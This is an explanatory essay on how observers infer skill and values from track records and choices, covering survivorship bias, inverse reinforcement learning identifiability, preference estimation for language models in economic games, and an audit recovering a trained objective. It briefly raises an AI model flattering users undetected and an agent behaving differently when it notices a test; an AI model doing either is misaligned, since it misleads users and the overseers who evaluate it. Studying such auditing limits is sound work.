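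If a singer has had ten hits in a row because of publicity, and the publicity continues, an observer has excellent reason to expect an eleventh, but little reason to expect the singer to succeed under a new name or to take singing lessons from them. The singer's luck therefore matters if the observer wants to learn from the singer, but not if the observer only wants more of the same results.

Real charts show a similar pattern. Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had reached places 22 to 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Some fall from the top is inevitable whenever luck matters, but luck that affects all acts alike would not by itself put the next-best acts ahead of the top ones. However,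 chart position is only a rough measure of talent, and listeners may tire of a singer whose last song was played constantly.

An observer also cannot rely on a simple rule such as "ignore the very top". In Liu and Tsay's exploratory survey of academics, the dip appeared among moderately highly cited papers, where more citations could go with fewer votes for a paper's impact, especially in management. They explain this with a different model, in which mediocre papers reach that middle range through a lucky start and strong reinforcement. Denrell and Liu's *The Outcome-Quality Dip* likewise shows that a product's higher market share can indicate lower expected quality when buyers care about popularity as well as quality. To know which results to distrust, the observer needs some idea of how success leads to further success in that field.

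### When survival stops being a good sign

Looking to the longest-surviving firms for good practice can be a mistake, as Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection Is Worse*. In their simulations, 50 firms each have a skill of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a performance equal to skill plus luck. A firm's luck stays the same throughout its life, as it might if the firm happened to start in a good location. In every period, the worst-performing 10% of firms leave and new ones replace them.

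The share of surviving firms that were skilled kept rising when luck followed a normal distribution. When luck followed a distribution with many more extreme values (a *t*-distribution with one degree of freedom), the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

The reason is that the score a firm needs to survive keeps going up. If that score is *c*, a skilled firm needs luck above *c* − 1 and an unskilled one needs luck above *c*. With equal numbers at the start and no new entrants, the share of skilled firms among the survivors is

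P(luck > c − 1) / [P(luck > c − 1) + P(luck > c)]

| Score needed to survive | Skilled share, normal luck | Skilled share, luck with extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

With normal luck, a score of 10 is almost impossible without the extra point from skill. With extreme luck, a firm that can reach 9 by chance can nearly as easily reach 10, so the extra point hardly matters. Denrell and colleagues prove that the skilled share returns to its starting value exactly when luck has a "long tail", meaning that, for any fixed margin, a value above a very high threshold almost certainly exceeds it by at least that margin.

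Another way to explain the falling share is that unskilled firms with ordinary luck fail early, so those that remain tend to be extraordinarily lucky and sit far above the cut-off. More of the remaining skilled firms have only moderately good luck, and these fail next.

This result depends on luck persisting. If each firm's luck changes independently every period, each survival is a new test, and Denrell and colleagues prove that the skilled share rises whatever the distribution of luck. The share also never falls if firms only have to meet a fixed standard rather than beat their rivals. But luck doesn't have to be completely constant. The result also appeared when firms' luck accumulated from one period to the next, provided that enough firms left each time, and when new firms had a 90% chance of copying a survivor's skill.

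The estimate of a 99% chance of success after 100 clean cases relied on those cases being independent. If all 100 went well because of the same lucky start, they provide only as much evidence as one case.

### When results remain informative

Results can still be evidence of merit. Liu, in *The winner shouldn't take it all*, accepts that success is associated with merit in the middle range of performance. In the table for singers, ability likewise rises steadily from five hits to nine. When luck has a modest effect and is roughly normally distributed, even extreme results are reliable evidence of merit.

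Enough independent trials can also reveal skill when luck strongly affects each result. *Beyond Chance?* compared online poker players who had ranked in the best 1% with those in the worst 1%, using hands they played later. The better players were ahead only slightly more than half the time after a few hands, but 75% of the time after 1,471 hands. Reaching 75% took 6,512 hands when the paper compared the best and worst tenths, because those groups are closer in skill. A poker player can play that many hands in a few months, but a chief executive may make only a handful of comparably important decisions in a whole career.

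The trials must also include the failures. Suppose 900 firms try a bold plan that works 10% of the time, and 100 firms try a cautious plan that works 30% of the time. Then 90 bold firms and 30 cautious ones will succeed. A reader who sees only the successful firms will find that three quarters of them were bold, although the cautious plan is three times as likely to work. Reading about more successful firms will only make that reader more confident in the bold plan.

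People have trouble correcting for this even when they know about it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of university or all graduated, then had them bet on a new firm. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still shifted their bets.

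An observer also needs to know how often people would succeed by chance. *Chance neglect in performance judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports that 1,387 people in China and the United States judged practices such as predicting a baby's sex before birth. Guessing is right about half the time, but many participants underestimated how often it would be, so a fortune-teller who was right 50 times out of 100 could look skilled to them.

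Observers who read only success stories will be too optimistic about agents, but those who gather their own experience can make the opposite mistake. Someone who has one bad meal at a restaurant may never go back, and never learn that the cook was ill that day. A diner who has an unusually good meal will return, and is likely to correct the mistaken impression. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that when learners choose what to sample in this way, most will underestimate an option's value even if they apply Bayes' rule. An observer who drops agents after early failures will therefore be too pessimistic about many of them.

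### Data that would settle a case

In the fertiliser village, an outsider who knows that 20% of crops have failed could work out how often half doses fail by learning what share of farmers use them. If everyone uses half doses, then half doses fail 20% of the time and the soil is suitable. If only half the farmers do, the full-dose farmers account for 5 percentage points of the failures and the half-dose farmers for the other 15, so half doses fail 30% of the time. Wolitzky therefore recommends publishing how many people have adopted an innovation. Publishing an early test of the innovation may help less than expected, because unless the test is conclusive, it changes only farmers' initial opinion, and later farmers can get stuck in the same way.

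Letting farmers run their own tests could work better. In this example, the tests would have to make half doses more than twice as common on suitable soil as on unsuitable soil. If 90% of farmers used half doses on suitable soil and 40% on unsuitable soil, 19% of crops would fail on suitable soil and 18% on unsuitable soil. Failed crops would then be slight evidence in favour of half doses, and learning from neighbours could lead the village to the right dose. It would also help if farmers knew what kind of soil each neighbour had, provided that half doses affect some kinds differently from others. Harvests on one kind of soil would then still be informative when those on another stopped being so.

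An observer needs results from fresh starts to separate skill from lasting luck, such as a singer's sales under another name, a manager's record at a second company, or a clinic's results after a change in which patients it receives. Ten years of results from the same lucky location can't separate the two. The observer also needs the results of everyone who used the same strategy, including those who went out of business, to rule out reckless risk-taking. For the cystic fibrosis centres, this means data on every programme that started antibiotics early, including its resistance rates and staffing costs as well as its patients' lung function.

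## How much of an agent's values its behaviour fixes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even an observer who sees every choice, rather than just the results, can't infer values without assuming something about the planner. Real observers usually know a little about the planner. A visitor to a clinic, for example, can reasonably assume that doctors mostly choose the treatment they think best and occasionally make mistakes. The second disagreement among the three views is about how much an observer can infer about values from such rough knowledge.

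### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Even an observer who knows the planner exactly can't recover every detail of an agent's reward function, because some changes to the rewards never affect what the agent does. The simplest example is rescaling. Doubling every reward doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action. For a noisily rational agent, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, the agent's consistency. An observer who doesn't know β therefore can't tell whether the agent has strong preferences but chooses carelessly, or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

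Rewards can also move from one step of a journey to another. Suppose a commuter can go straight from home to the office or stop at a café on the way, and values a reward 0.9 times as much if it comes one step later (γ = 0.9). The table shows two possible reward functions. The commuter enjoys arriving with coffee for colleagues in the first and the café itself in the second.

| Step | Likes bringing coffee | Likes the café |
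|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 8 | 8 |
| Home to café | 0 | 9 |
| Café to office | 10 | 0 |

Stopping at the café is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the first case and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 in the second. Going straight to work is worth 8 in both. The commuter therefore stops at the café in both cases, and a noisily rational commuter would stop there equally often in both.

To get from the first column to the second, attach a number Φ to each state and add

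γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. Here Φ is 10 for the café and 0 for home and the office. The step into the café gains 0.9 × 10 = 9. The step out loses 10, which is also worth 9 from the commuter's point of view at home. On a longer path, each state's Φ comes in on arrival and goes out again on departure. If Φ is zero where the journey ends, everything cancels except the Φ of the starting point, which the agent can't change. Computer scientists call this potential shaping.

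Reward can also move between the possible results of a single action without changing behaviour. Suppose a treatment works half the time. A clinic that values a cure at 10 and a failed treatment at 0 expects a value of 5 from treating someone. A clinic that values every treatment at 5 whether or not it works, perhaps because an insurer pays for it, expects the same value, so the two clinics will treat the same patients.

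Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of these three changes: rescaling, shaping, and moving reward between results while keeping the average the same.

### What an observer can recover

If an agent is noisily rational and the observer knows β, the agent's behaviour fixes its reward function except for shaping and moving reward between an action's possible results. Every reward function that fits the behaviour then ranks all policies correctly in the setting where the observer watched. An observer who infers the agent's values before choosing a policy could therefore find one that serves the agent better than its own. Skalse and Abate proved the same for agents that maximise their reward plus a bonus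 for varying their actions, another common assumption in IRL.

An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less about its values than one that sometimes does. Its behaviour shows which actions are best but, except in the most trivial settings, not how the others compare. Suppose action A is worth 10. A perfect agent always picks A, whether the alternative is worth 8 or 1. A noisily rational agent makes larger mistakes less often, so its error rate shows how much worse the alternative is. With β = 0.5, it picks the alternative 27% of the time when the alternative is worth 8 and about 1% when the alternative is worth 1.

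These guarantees hold only in the setting the observer watched. If the commuter becomes impatient, so that γ falls to 0.5, stopping at the café is worth 5 to the commuter who likes bringing coffee and 9 to the one who likes the café. The first now goes straight to work, while the second still stops. The two clinics also behave differently if resistance cuts the cure rate to 10%, because treating is then worth 1 to the clinic that values cures and still 5 to the other.

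Even a tiny change can be enough. Set Φ for the café to −100, so that the step in is worth −90 and the step out 110. With γ at 0.9 the detour is again worth 9, so this odd reward function fits too. At 0.89 it puts the detour at 7.9, below the 8 for going straight to work, although the commuter who likes bringing coffee would still get 8.9 from stopping. Skalse and Abate proved this in general, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 is the largest possible difference. Whatever behaviour the observer has seen, the reward functions that fit it include some that differ by up to 1 once the discount factor or the dynamics change at all. (The discount factor matters only where actions make some difference to what happens next.)

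This is a worst case, and few observers would believe rewards of −90 and 110. But the usual ways of choosing a sensible reward function don't reliably pick the right one. Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards would favour the commuter who likes the café, because that commuter's rewards add up to 17 rather than 18.

### When the observer is wrong about the planner

Nobody knows exactly how a person or an AI system turns values into choices. Skalse and Abate therefore worked out how wrong the observer can be about this before the inference fails. The table assumes the observer is right about the dynamics and the discount factor.

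| What the observer assumes | What the agent may really do | What the observer still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality with a certain β | Follow the same rule with any other β | The order of all policies |
| Noisy rationality | Take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Which policies are best |
| The agent always takes a best action | Nothing else | No guarantee |

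The second row covers a lot of ordinary human error. An observer can be quite wrong about how often people make mistakes and still learn what would be best for them, as long as people's most frequent choice is the right one. The row does not cover people whose usual choice is a mistake, such as someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop.

The discount factor is a more serious problem. Skalse and Abate proved that if the observer gets it even slightly wrong, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 on their scale, a level at which the inferred reward function is nearly unrelated to the true one. The same is true of mistakes about the dynamics. People's impatience doesn't follow a constant discount factor, although all the standard methods assume it does. The walker who gave in at the door of the doughnut shop, for example, was discounting hyperbolically.

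How much this matters in practice depends on what else the observer knows. Suppose the commuter's real discount factor is 0.8. The detour is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the commuter stops at the café half the time. An observer who assumes 0.9 and already knows that the café itself is worth nothing will solve 0.9*x* = 8 and value bringing coffee at 8.9 instead of 10, which is a mild error. The large errors come from reward functions that this observer has already ruled out, using knowledge that did not come from the commuter's choices.

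Small errors in measuring behaviour can be just as harmful in theory. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but they have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate rely on such nearly indifferent agents in their proof, and accept that these agents may be rare. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human irrationality led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and a less wrong model led to smaller ones. So improving the model of the planner seems to help, but nobody can say in advance that a nearly correct model will give nearly correct rewards.

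### The same values in different settings

The impatient commuter suggests a way to reduce the ambiguity. If the observer knows β, the frequency of each choice shows how much better one route is than the other. With β at 1, a commuter who stops at the café 73% of the time values the detour 1 more than the direct route, and one who stops 5% of the time values it 3 less. Suppose the observer sees the first figure when γ is 0.9 and the second when γ is 0.5. Then

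café step + 0.9 × last step − direct route = 1

café step + 0.5 × last step − direct route = −3

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.4 × last step = 4, so the last step is worth 10, which means the commuter likes bringing coffee. The only remaining unknown is a constant that could be added to both routes from home without ever affecting a choice.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this succeeds in general. They assume agents that maximise reward plus λ times the entropy of their actions, a measure of how varied those actions are. If π(*a* given *s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, the reward function must then have the form

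R(s, a) = λ log π(a given s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

where *v*(*s*) is the long-run value of state *s*. In a single environment any *v* will do, which leaves one unknown number for every state. A second environment with the same rewards gives a second formula for *R*, with its own *v*. Setting the two equal removes *R* and leaves one linear equation for each action in each state. With *n* states there are 2*n* unknowns. If 2*n* − 1 of the equations are independent, the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant.

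Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 squares. Observing one agent in a version of the grid where 20% of moves were random, and another where 40% were, was enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. Observing two agents that differed only in their discount factors was also enough.

But if some part of the world changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of agents is enough to reveal how they value it. A farmer may love sunny days but can't change the weather, so no choice reveals that preference. An observer who wants to predict or assist the farmer can ignore the preference because it never affects a decision.

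Rolland and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for that purpose. The observer can work out what is best in a new environment if watching an agent there would add nothing to what the observer already knows about the rewards. To check this, the observer needs to know the new environment's dynamics and discount factor, but doesn't need to see any behaviour there. In a grid where wind also pushed the agent around, an observer that had watched four agents under different winds could find the best policy for any other pattern of wind, although it never identified the rewards.

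The other example is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The observer needed 799 independent equations to identify the firm's rewards, but watching the firm in two environments gave only 552. The weaker condition still held for a third environment in which productivity was at least 15 times as volatile. When the observer knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, it could identify the reward function completely.

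Comparing these results with Skalse and Abate's shows that the trouble with new settings comes from having watched the agent in only one. But the observer has to know how each environment works and that the values stayed the same. That is easier with one agent whose circumstances change than with two different agents, so a clinic whose mix of patients changes while its staff stay would be a good subject. The observer also still has to know the planner.

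### Uncertain decisions and slow ones

Difficult decisions also reveal more about a person's values than easy ones. If a traveller has a perfectly reliable negative test for a dangerous disease, nobody would order a quarantine, whatever they think about freedom and public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, people who weigh freedom and public health differently will decide differently. This is the main idea of *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021).

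Take an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *q* be the probability that the patient is having one. Let *c* be the cost of treating someone who isn't, and 1 − *c* the cost of failing to treat someone who is. Treating is the better choice when

(1 − q) × c ≤ q × (1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c

The doctor's values determine theризk threshold, *c*, at which the doctor treats. If a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, *c* is 0.1 and the doctor treats anyone with at least a 10% risk. An observer who sees the doctor treat every patient at 12% or above and none at 8% or below can conclude that the doctor thinks a missed heart attack is between about 7 and 12 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, the risk *q* would always be 0 or 1, and any threshold between them would fit the doctor's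 behaviour.

The number of decisions an observer needs to see is proportional to 1/(*p*ε), where ε is the desired precision and *p* measures how common it is for patients to be near the threshold. Doubling the precision therefore takes about twice as many decisions, whereas estimating an average twice as precisely takes four times as many observations. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that, under certain assumptions, the observer can recover *c* exactly from a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, such as one of the test results.

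However, the method relies on the true value of *q*. A doctor who starts treating at a true risk of 10% may think a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, or may think the two errors are equally bad and believe that such patients have a 50% risk. The cystic fibrosis programmes pose the same difficulty, and an observer could reduce it by asking the staff how likely they think resistance is. Staff can report a risk estimate more easily than a value, and the observer can compare the estimate with the real figure.

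The time a decision takes is another source of evidence. Psychologists often describe a choice between two options as a build-up of evidence. It drifts at an average speed *v* towards the better option, with random noise along the way, until it reaches a threshold at distance *a* on one side or the other. A stronger preference makes *v* larger, and a more cautious person sets a higher *a*. If the noise has a standard size of 1, then

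probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Choices alone fix only the product *av*. Suppose two people each pick A over B 88% of the time, which makes *av* equal to 1. One takes 0.76 seconds on average and the other takes 3.05. The first has *a* = 1 and *v* = 1, and the second has *a* = 2 and *v* = 0.5. They make the same choices, but the second has half as strong a preference and is twice as cautious. Decision times can thus separate the strength of a preference from the care with which someone acts on it, which is the ambiguity that rescaling leaves.

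In Bavard and colleagues' experiment, decision times added nothing for observers who also saw the choices, probably because these observers could already infer most of the same information from choices over many different splits. Decision times should be more useful when an observer has seen only a few choices. Using them requires a further assumption about why a person decided slowly, since the person may have been distracted.

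### Three language models in three games

Researchers can put an AI system through thousands of situations designed to tell its motives apart, which they can rarely do with people. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with three fairly small language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played with a scripted partner and knew the rule that partner followed. A game lasted one to five rounds, and each player received 10 tokens per round.

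In the public goods game, a token given to a common fund returned less than one token to the giver but normally left the two players better off in total. In the collective-risk game, both players risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contributions fell below a threshold. In the common-pool game, they harvested a shared stock that could collapse. Choices also affected the environment, and the model could calculate the size of the effect from the instructions.

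Abels and colleagues assumed that a model values an outcome at

m × [(1 − k) × own money + k × partner's money] − q × gap between them + e × environment

Here *k* measures altruism, and *m*, *q* and *e* are the weights on money, equality and the environment. A negative *q* means the model prefers inequality. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1, which fixes their scale, since it can't be inferred from choices. Five more numbers describe the planner: how consistently the model picks better actions, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat itself and how often it acts at random.

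A low contribution could come from selfishness, short-sightedness or discounting. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to estimate values and errors together. Their prior gave higher probability to explanations with few errors, which is a numerical form of the principle of charity.

They gave each model 24 sets of instructions, such as to care only about its own money or to want bigger gaps between people. One set described an agent that cares about nothing, so only the other 23 had target weights to compare with the estimates. They collected about 1,400 plays for each model, game and set of instructions. They also gave the models 15 tests in which people usually reveal their preferences by choosing among fixed options, ten of which were established tests from economics and psychology.

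The estimates correlated fairly well with the instructed targets, at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. But much of this correlation comes from the extremes, as the averages in the table show.

| Instruction | Target | Games | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Full altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
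| All weight on money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Half the weight on money | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| A third of the weight on money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

In the games, the estimates barely distinguished a weight of a third from a weight of a half. They also varied between games. When the instructions were to care only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.98 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

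The tests and the games differed most when the language models had no instructions about what to value. In the tests, all three weighed their partner's money about as heavily as their own and put considerable weight on the environment. In the games, their altruism was close to zero, and their weight on the environment was usually much lower and sometimes close to zero. In every game, the language models earned more than a model fitted to their test answers predicted. This was true even in the last round, when there was no future to plan for, so poor planning can't explain all of the difference. One possible reason is that each test isolates one or two motives, whereas the games set several against each other. The study can't confirm this, because the tests and the games also differed in other ways.

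Abels and colleagues applied all the estimates fitted in one game to a different game without adjustment, and compared the resulting predictions with those of a benchmark, a perfect planner that followed the instructions exactly. There are 18 such transfers, six for each language model. The transferred estimates usually predicted the chosen action more accurately than the benchmark did. They were modestly less accurate only in transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen and from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse. In every transfer, the estimates also gave a higher probability to the actions the models took. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmark allows for no mistakes and so does very badly whenever one occurs.

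A comparison within each game is stronger evidence that the values mattered. Predictions for new scenarios got worse when the researchers fixed the values at those in the instructions and fitted only the errors, and also when they fitted the values but assumed almost perfect rationality. So fitting the values and fitting the errors both helped to predict behaviour.

The researchers in this study knew what they had told the models to value, but nobody knew the models' true objectives. A mismatch between the instructions and the estimate could therefore mean that a model ignored its instructions or that the estimate was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that fitting values and errors together doesn't prove that the fit separated them correctly.

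### An audit with a known answer

In *The Alignment Auditor*, by contrast, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) knew the objective because they had trained it in. They trained a copy of a language model to write less toxic text, using scores from a program that detects toxicity. They then tried to recover this objective from pairs of short responses to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the trained copy.

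Their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of the text and assumes that the trained copy's text is probably the better one, with the probability given by the usual exponential rule. It starts with a wide range of possible weights and narrows it over several rounds as more pairs arrive. The remaining spread measures how ambiguous the reward still is, and a high spread on a particular prompt is a reason not to rely on the inferred reward there. To check the result, they trained the original model on the inferred reward, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real reward. The method also worked for helpfulness, again with a known reward.

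This is good evidence that the method can recover an objective from behaviour when its assumptions roughly hold. An auditor of a commercial system would be in a weaker position, because the final check compares the result with training on the true reward, which an auditor would not have. A narrowing range of weights isn't evidence that the assumptions are right, because the range also narrows around a wrong answer if the true reward depends on something outside the list of features. The method also relies on differences between the model's texts and the original model's, so it could not detect flattery if both models had learned to flatter users equally.

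### Settings that separate rival explanations

Good predictions are most informative where the rival explanations imply different behaviour. In the common-pool game, a player who cares only about money will often hold back, because overharvesting reduces its own returns. Restraint there is therefore weak evidence of concern for the environment. Abels and colleagues therefore included versions of the public goods game in which contributions harm the environment, so that a player who cares about its partner and one who cares about the environment should do opposite things.

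The collective-risk game allows an even simpler test. Suppose the contributions are *d* tokens short of the threshold, and falling short brings a risk *r* of losing a fraction *f* of what a player has kept. Paying the shortfall leaves the player with 10 − *d*. Paying nothing leaves 10 − 10*rf* on average. So a selfish player should pay only if

d < 10 × r × f

Suppose the shortfall is 5 tokens. If the risk is 90% and the player would lose everything, the right-hand side is 9, and both selfish and generous players should pay. If the risk is 50% and the player would lose half, the right-hand side is 2.5, and only a player who cares about something besides its own money should pay. An observer who has seen only the first situation cannot tell which kind of player this is, and would learn more from one game of the second kind than from a hundred of the first.

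The three views lead to different predictions about such a test. Someone who trusts track records would predict that the player will go on paying, as it always has. Someone who has inferred its values, along with its usual errors, would predict a change when the incentives change. If predictions from inferred values are no more accurate than those from track records across many such situations, inferring values was wasted effort. The transfers between games suggest it was worthwhile, but there the fitted models were compared with a perfect planner. A stricter test would also include a predictor that uses no information about values and just assumes that habits, such as how much a model usually gives, carry over. We would also have to assume that the agent doesn't behave differently when it notices a test.

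The third view is right that no test of this kind can rule out the sign reversal. But much of what observers disagree about does affect behaviour in some situations. For example, a clinic's staff might prescribe antibiotics early because they underestimate resistance, or because they know the risk and accept it. Showing them accurate figures should make them wait longer in the first case and change nothing in the second.

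## What a single moral score reveals

Families choosing a hospital and companies choosing an AI system can seldom run tests that distinguish one motive from another. They are more likely to find a star rating or a percentage. Whoever produced that score had to decide which qualities count and how much, and an observer with other priorities may rank the same agents differently.

Suppose a rater marks two financial advisers out of 10 for honesty and for how much they benefit their clients. Ada gets 9 for honesty and 1 for benefit, and Ben gets 5 for each. With equal weights, both have an overall score of 5. An observer who gives honesty a weight of 0.3 and benefit a weight of 0.7 values Ada at 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4 and Ben at 5.0. An observer with the opposite weights values Ada at 6.6 and Ben at 5.0. The choice between the advisers matters a good deal to both observers, but they couldn't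 tell that from the overall scores.

The simplest remedy is to publish the marks for honesty and benefit separately. A second score with different weights would also work. If Ada scores 5 with equal weights and 3.4 with weights of 0.3 for honesty and 0.7 for benefit, her marks must be 9 for honesty and 1 for benefit. In general, an observer needs as many independent scores as there are components to work out every mark.

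### When a higher score settles the matter

If the observer has only the one score, how much higher must it be to guarantee that an agent is better by the observer's own standards? Let *xᵢ* be an agent's mark on component *i*, *wᵢ* the weight that the score gives this component, and *vᵢ* the weight that the observer gives it. The score *S* and the observer's valuation *U* are then

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and U = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …

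Suppose the observer's weights are always between *c* and *C* times the score's weights, so that *cwᵢ* ≤ *vᵢ* ≤ *Cwᵢ*. If no mark is negative, we can multiply through by *xᵢ* and add up the components:

c × S ≤ U ≤ C × S

An agent A is therefore worth at least *cS*(A), and an agent B is worth at most *CS*(B). So A is certainly better if

S(A) / S(B) > C / c

The guarantee fails at lower ratios, because A may have earned its whole score on the component the observer cares about least, and B on the one they care about most. For the observer who weights honesty 0.3 and benefit 0.7, *c* is 0.6 and *C* is 1.4, so one score must be more than 2.3 times the other for the guarantee to hold.

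An observer can conclude more from a score when marks are capped at 10. An adviser who scores 8 with equal weights must have at least 6 for both honesty and benefit, and so is worth at least 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 to the observer. An adviser who scores 5 is worth at most 7, with 0 for honesty and 10 for benefit. The adviser who scores 8 is therefore certainly better, although the ratio of the scores is only 1.6.

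The guarantee disappears if the score leaves out something the observer cares about, because *C* then has no limit. For example, a ranking of clinics by lung function guarantees nothing to a family that also cares about resistant infections. The guarantee can also fail if marks can be negative. With equal weights, an adviser with −10 for honesty and 30 for benefit scores 10, ten times as much as an adviser with 1 for each. But an observer who gives honesty a weight of 0.8 and benefit 0.2 values the first adviser at −2 and the second at 1.

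These are worst cases, and a score is usually a better guide than they suggest. Suppose honesty and benefit vary equally from one adviser to another, with a correlation of ρ. For the observer with weights of 0.3 and 0.7,

correlation between score and valuation = √[0.5(1 + ρ) / (0.58 + 0.42ρ)]

If honesty and benefit are unrelated, this comes to 0.93, so the equal-weight score is nearly as good as the observer's own. But if less honest advisers strongly tend to provide more benefit (ρ = −0.9), it falls to 0.50. A score is therefore least useful when agents face a steep trade-off between the two, which is also when the observer's own weights matter most.

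### Learning an agent's weights from its choices

The marks show how Ada behaves, but not how she weighs honesty against benefit. An observer who can also watch her choose, and who knows how honest and how beneficial each option is, needs to infer only the weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) split the problem this way in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

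In one example, a driver can go through the city centre, which uses 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, or take the highway, which uses 2.1 of time and 1.2 of fuel. The driver cares twice as much about time as about fuel. The weighted total is 2 × 1.8 + 2.0 = 5.6 for the city route and 2 × 2.1 + 1.2 = 5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway, even though it is slower. If the two weights add up to 1, this choice shows only that the weight on time is below 0.73, though someone watching might wrongly conclude that the driver cares more about fuel. Other journeys, with other trade-offs, would narrow the range of possible weights.

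Their program first learns what each value means in practice. Experts judge how much better one sequence of actions serves a particular value than another, and a neural network learns to score each action to fit these judgments. The program then uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to find the weights on these values that would lead a noisily rational agent to take each action about as often as the real agent does.

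Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated firefighters who balanced good professional practice against saving people at any cost. The program recovered every weight to within 0.002. But the researchers gave it the firefighters' full policies, whereas a real observer would have only a sample of their behaviour.

The program estimated values less accurately for simulated drivers who cared about fuel, comfort and time on part of Shanghai's road network. One driver's weights for these were 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, but still reproduced the driver's routes. Roads that save time on this network also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same journeys. The error would matter in a car that burned more fuel on fast roads, because the program would predict that the driver would slow down a little to save fuel, and the driver wouldn't.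 Similarly, if honest advice is usually also the most profitable advice, Ada's clients can't tell from her choices which of the two she cares about.

The method also requires the observer to list the relevant values in advance. It assumes that everyone understands those values the same way and that agents add them up with fixed weights. The last assumption doesn't hold for someone who refuses to lie whatever the benefit.

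### Hidden types behind a total

Sometimes the observer sees only how often people chose each option in total, not who chose what. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), by Kops, Manzini and colleagues, studies when such totals reveal how many people are of each type.

Suppose a canteen sells salad, omelettes and steak. Vegans always buy salad. Half the vegetarians buy salad and half buy an omelette. The remaining customers are meat-eaters, of whom 20% buy salad, 20% an omelette and 60% steak. Today, 50% of all customers bought salad, 20% an omelette and 30% steak. Only meat-eaters buy steak, and 60% of them do, so they must be half of the customers. A fifth of them buy omelettes, which is 10% of all customers. The other 10% who bought omelettes must be vegetarians, and since only half the vegetarians buy omelettes, vegetarians are 20% of the customers. The remaining 30% are vegans.

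The calculation works because we can pair each type with a different dish that it might buy (vegans with salad, vegetarians with omelettes and meat-eaters with steak). Kops and colleagues prove that if such a pairing exists, an observer can recover the shares for almost all possible buying habits, and if only one exists, for all of them. If none exists, the observer can't recover the shares from any amount of sales data. For example, people who avoid animal products for the animals' sake and people who avoid them for their health can both buy only salad. That leaves one dish for two types, so the observer can't tell from sales how many people have each motive.

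If there is a suitable pairing, the equations have a solution, but the observer must still know how often each type buys each dish. When people choose on several occasions, the observer can sometimes learn these frequencies from the data too.

### One agent's share of a group's score

A score may also belong to a whole team, which makes it hard to tell whom to copy. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) estimates an agent's contribution by its Exchange Value, which is how much the team's score would change, on average, if that agent replaced another one chosen at random.

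Suppose four cooks work in pairs, and a restaurant scores every pair.

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Cleo and Dev | 9 |
| Cleo and Eve | 8 |
| Dev and Eve | 7 |
| Cleo and Finn | 5 |
| Dev and Finn | 4 |
| Eve and Finn | 3 |

Pairs with Finn score 4 on average and pairs without him score 8, so his Exchange Value is the difference, −4. The same calculation gives 2.7 for Cleo, 1.3 for Dev and 0 for Eve. An apprentice who copied everyone in the four best pairs would copy Finn, who is in one of those pairs only because he worked with Cleo.

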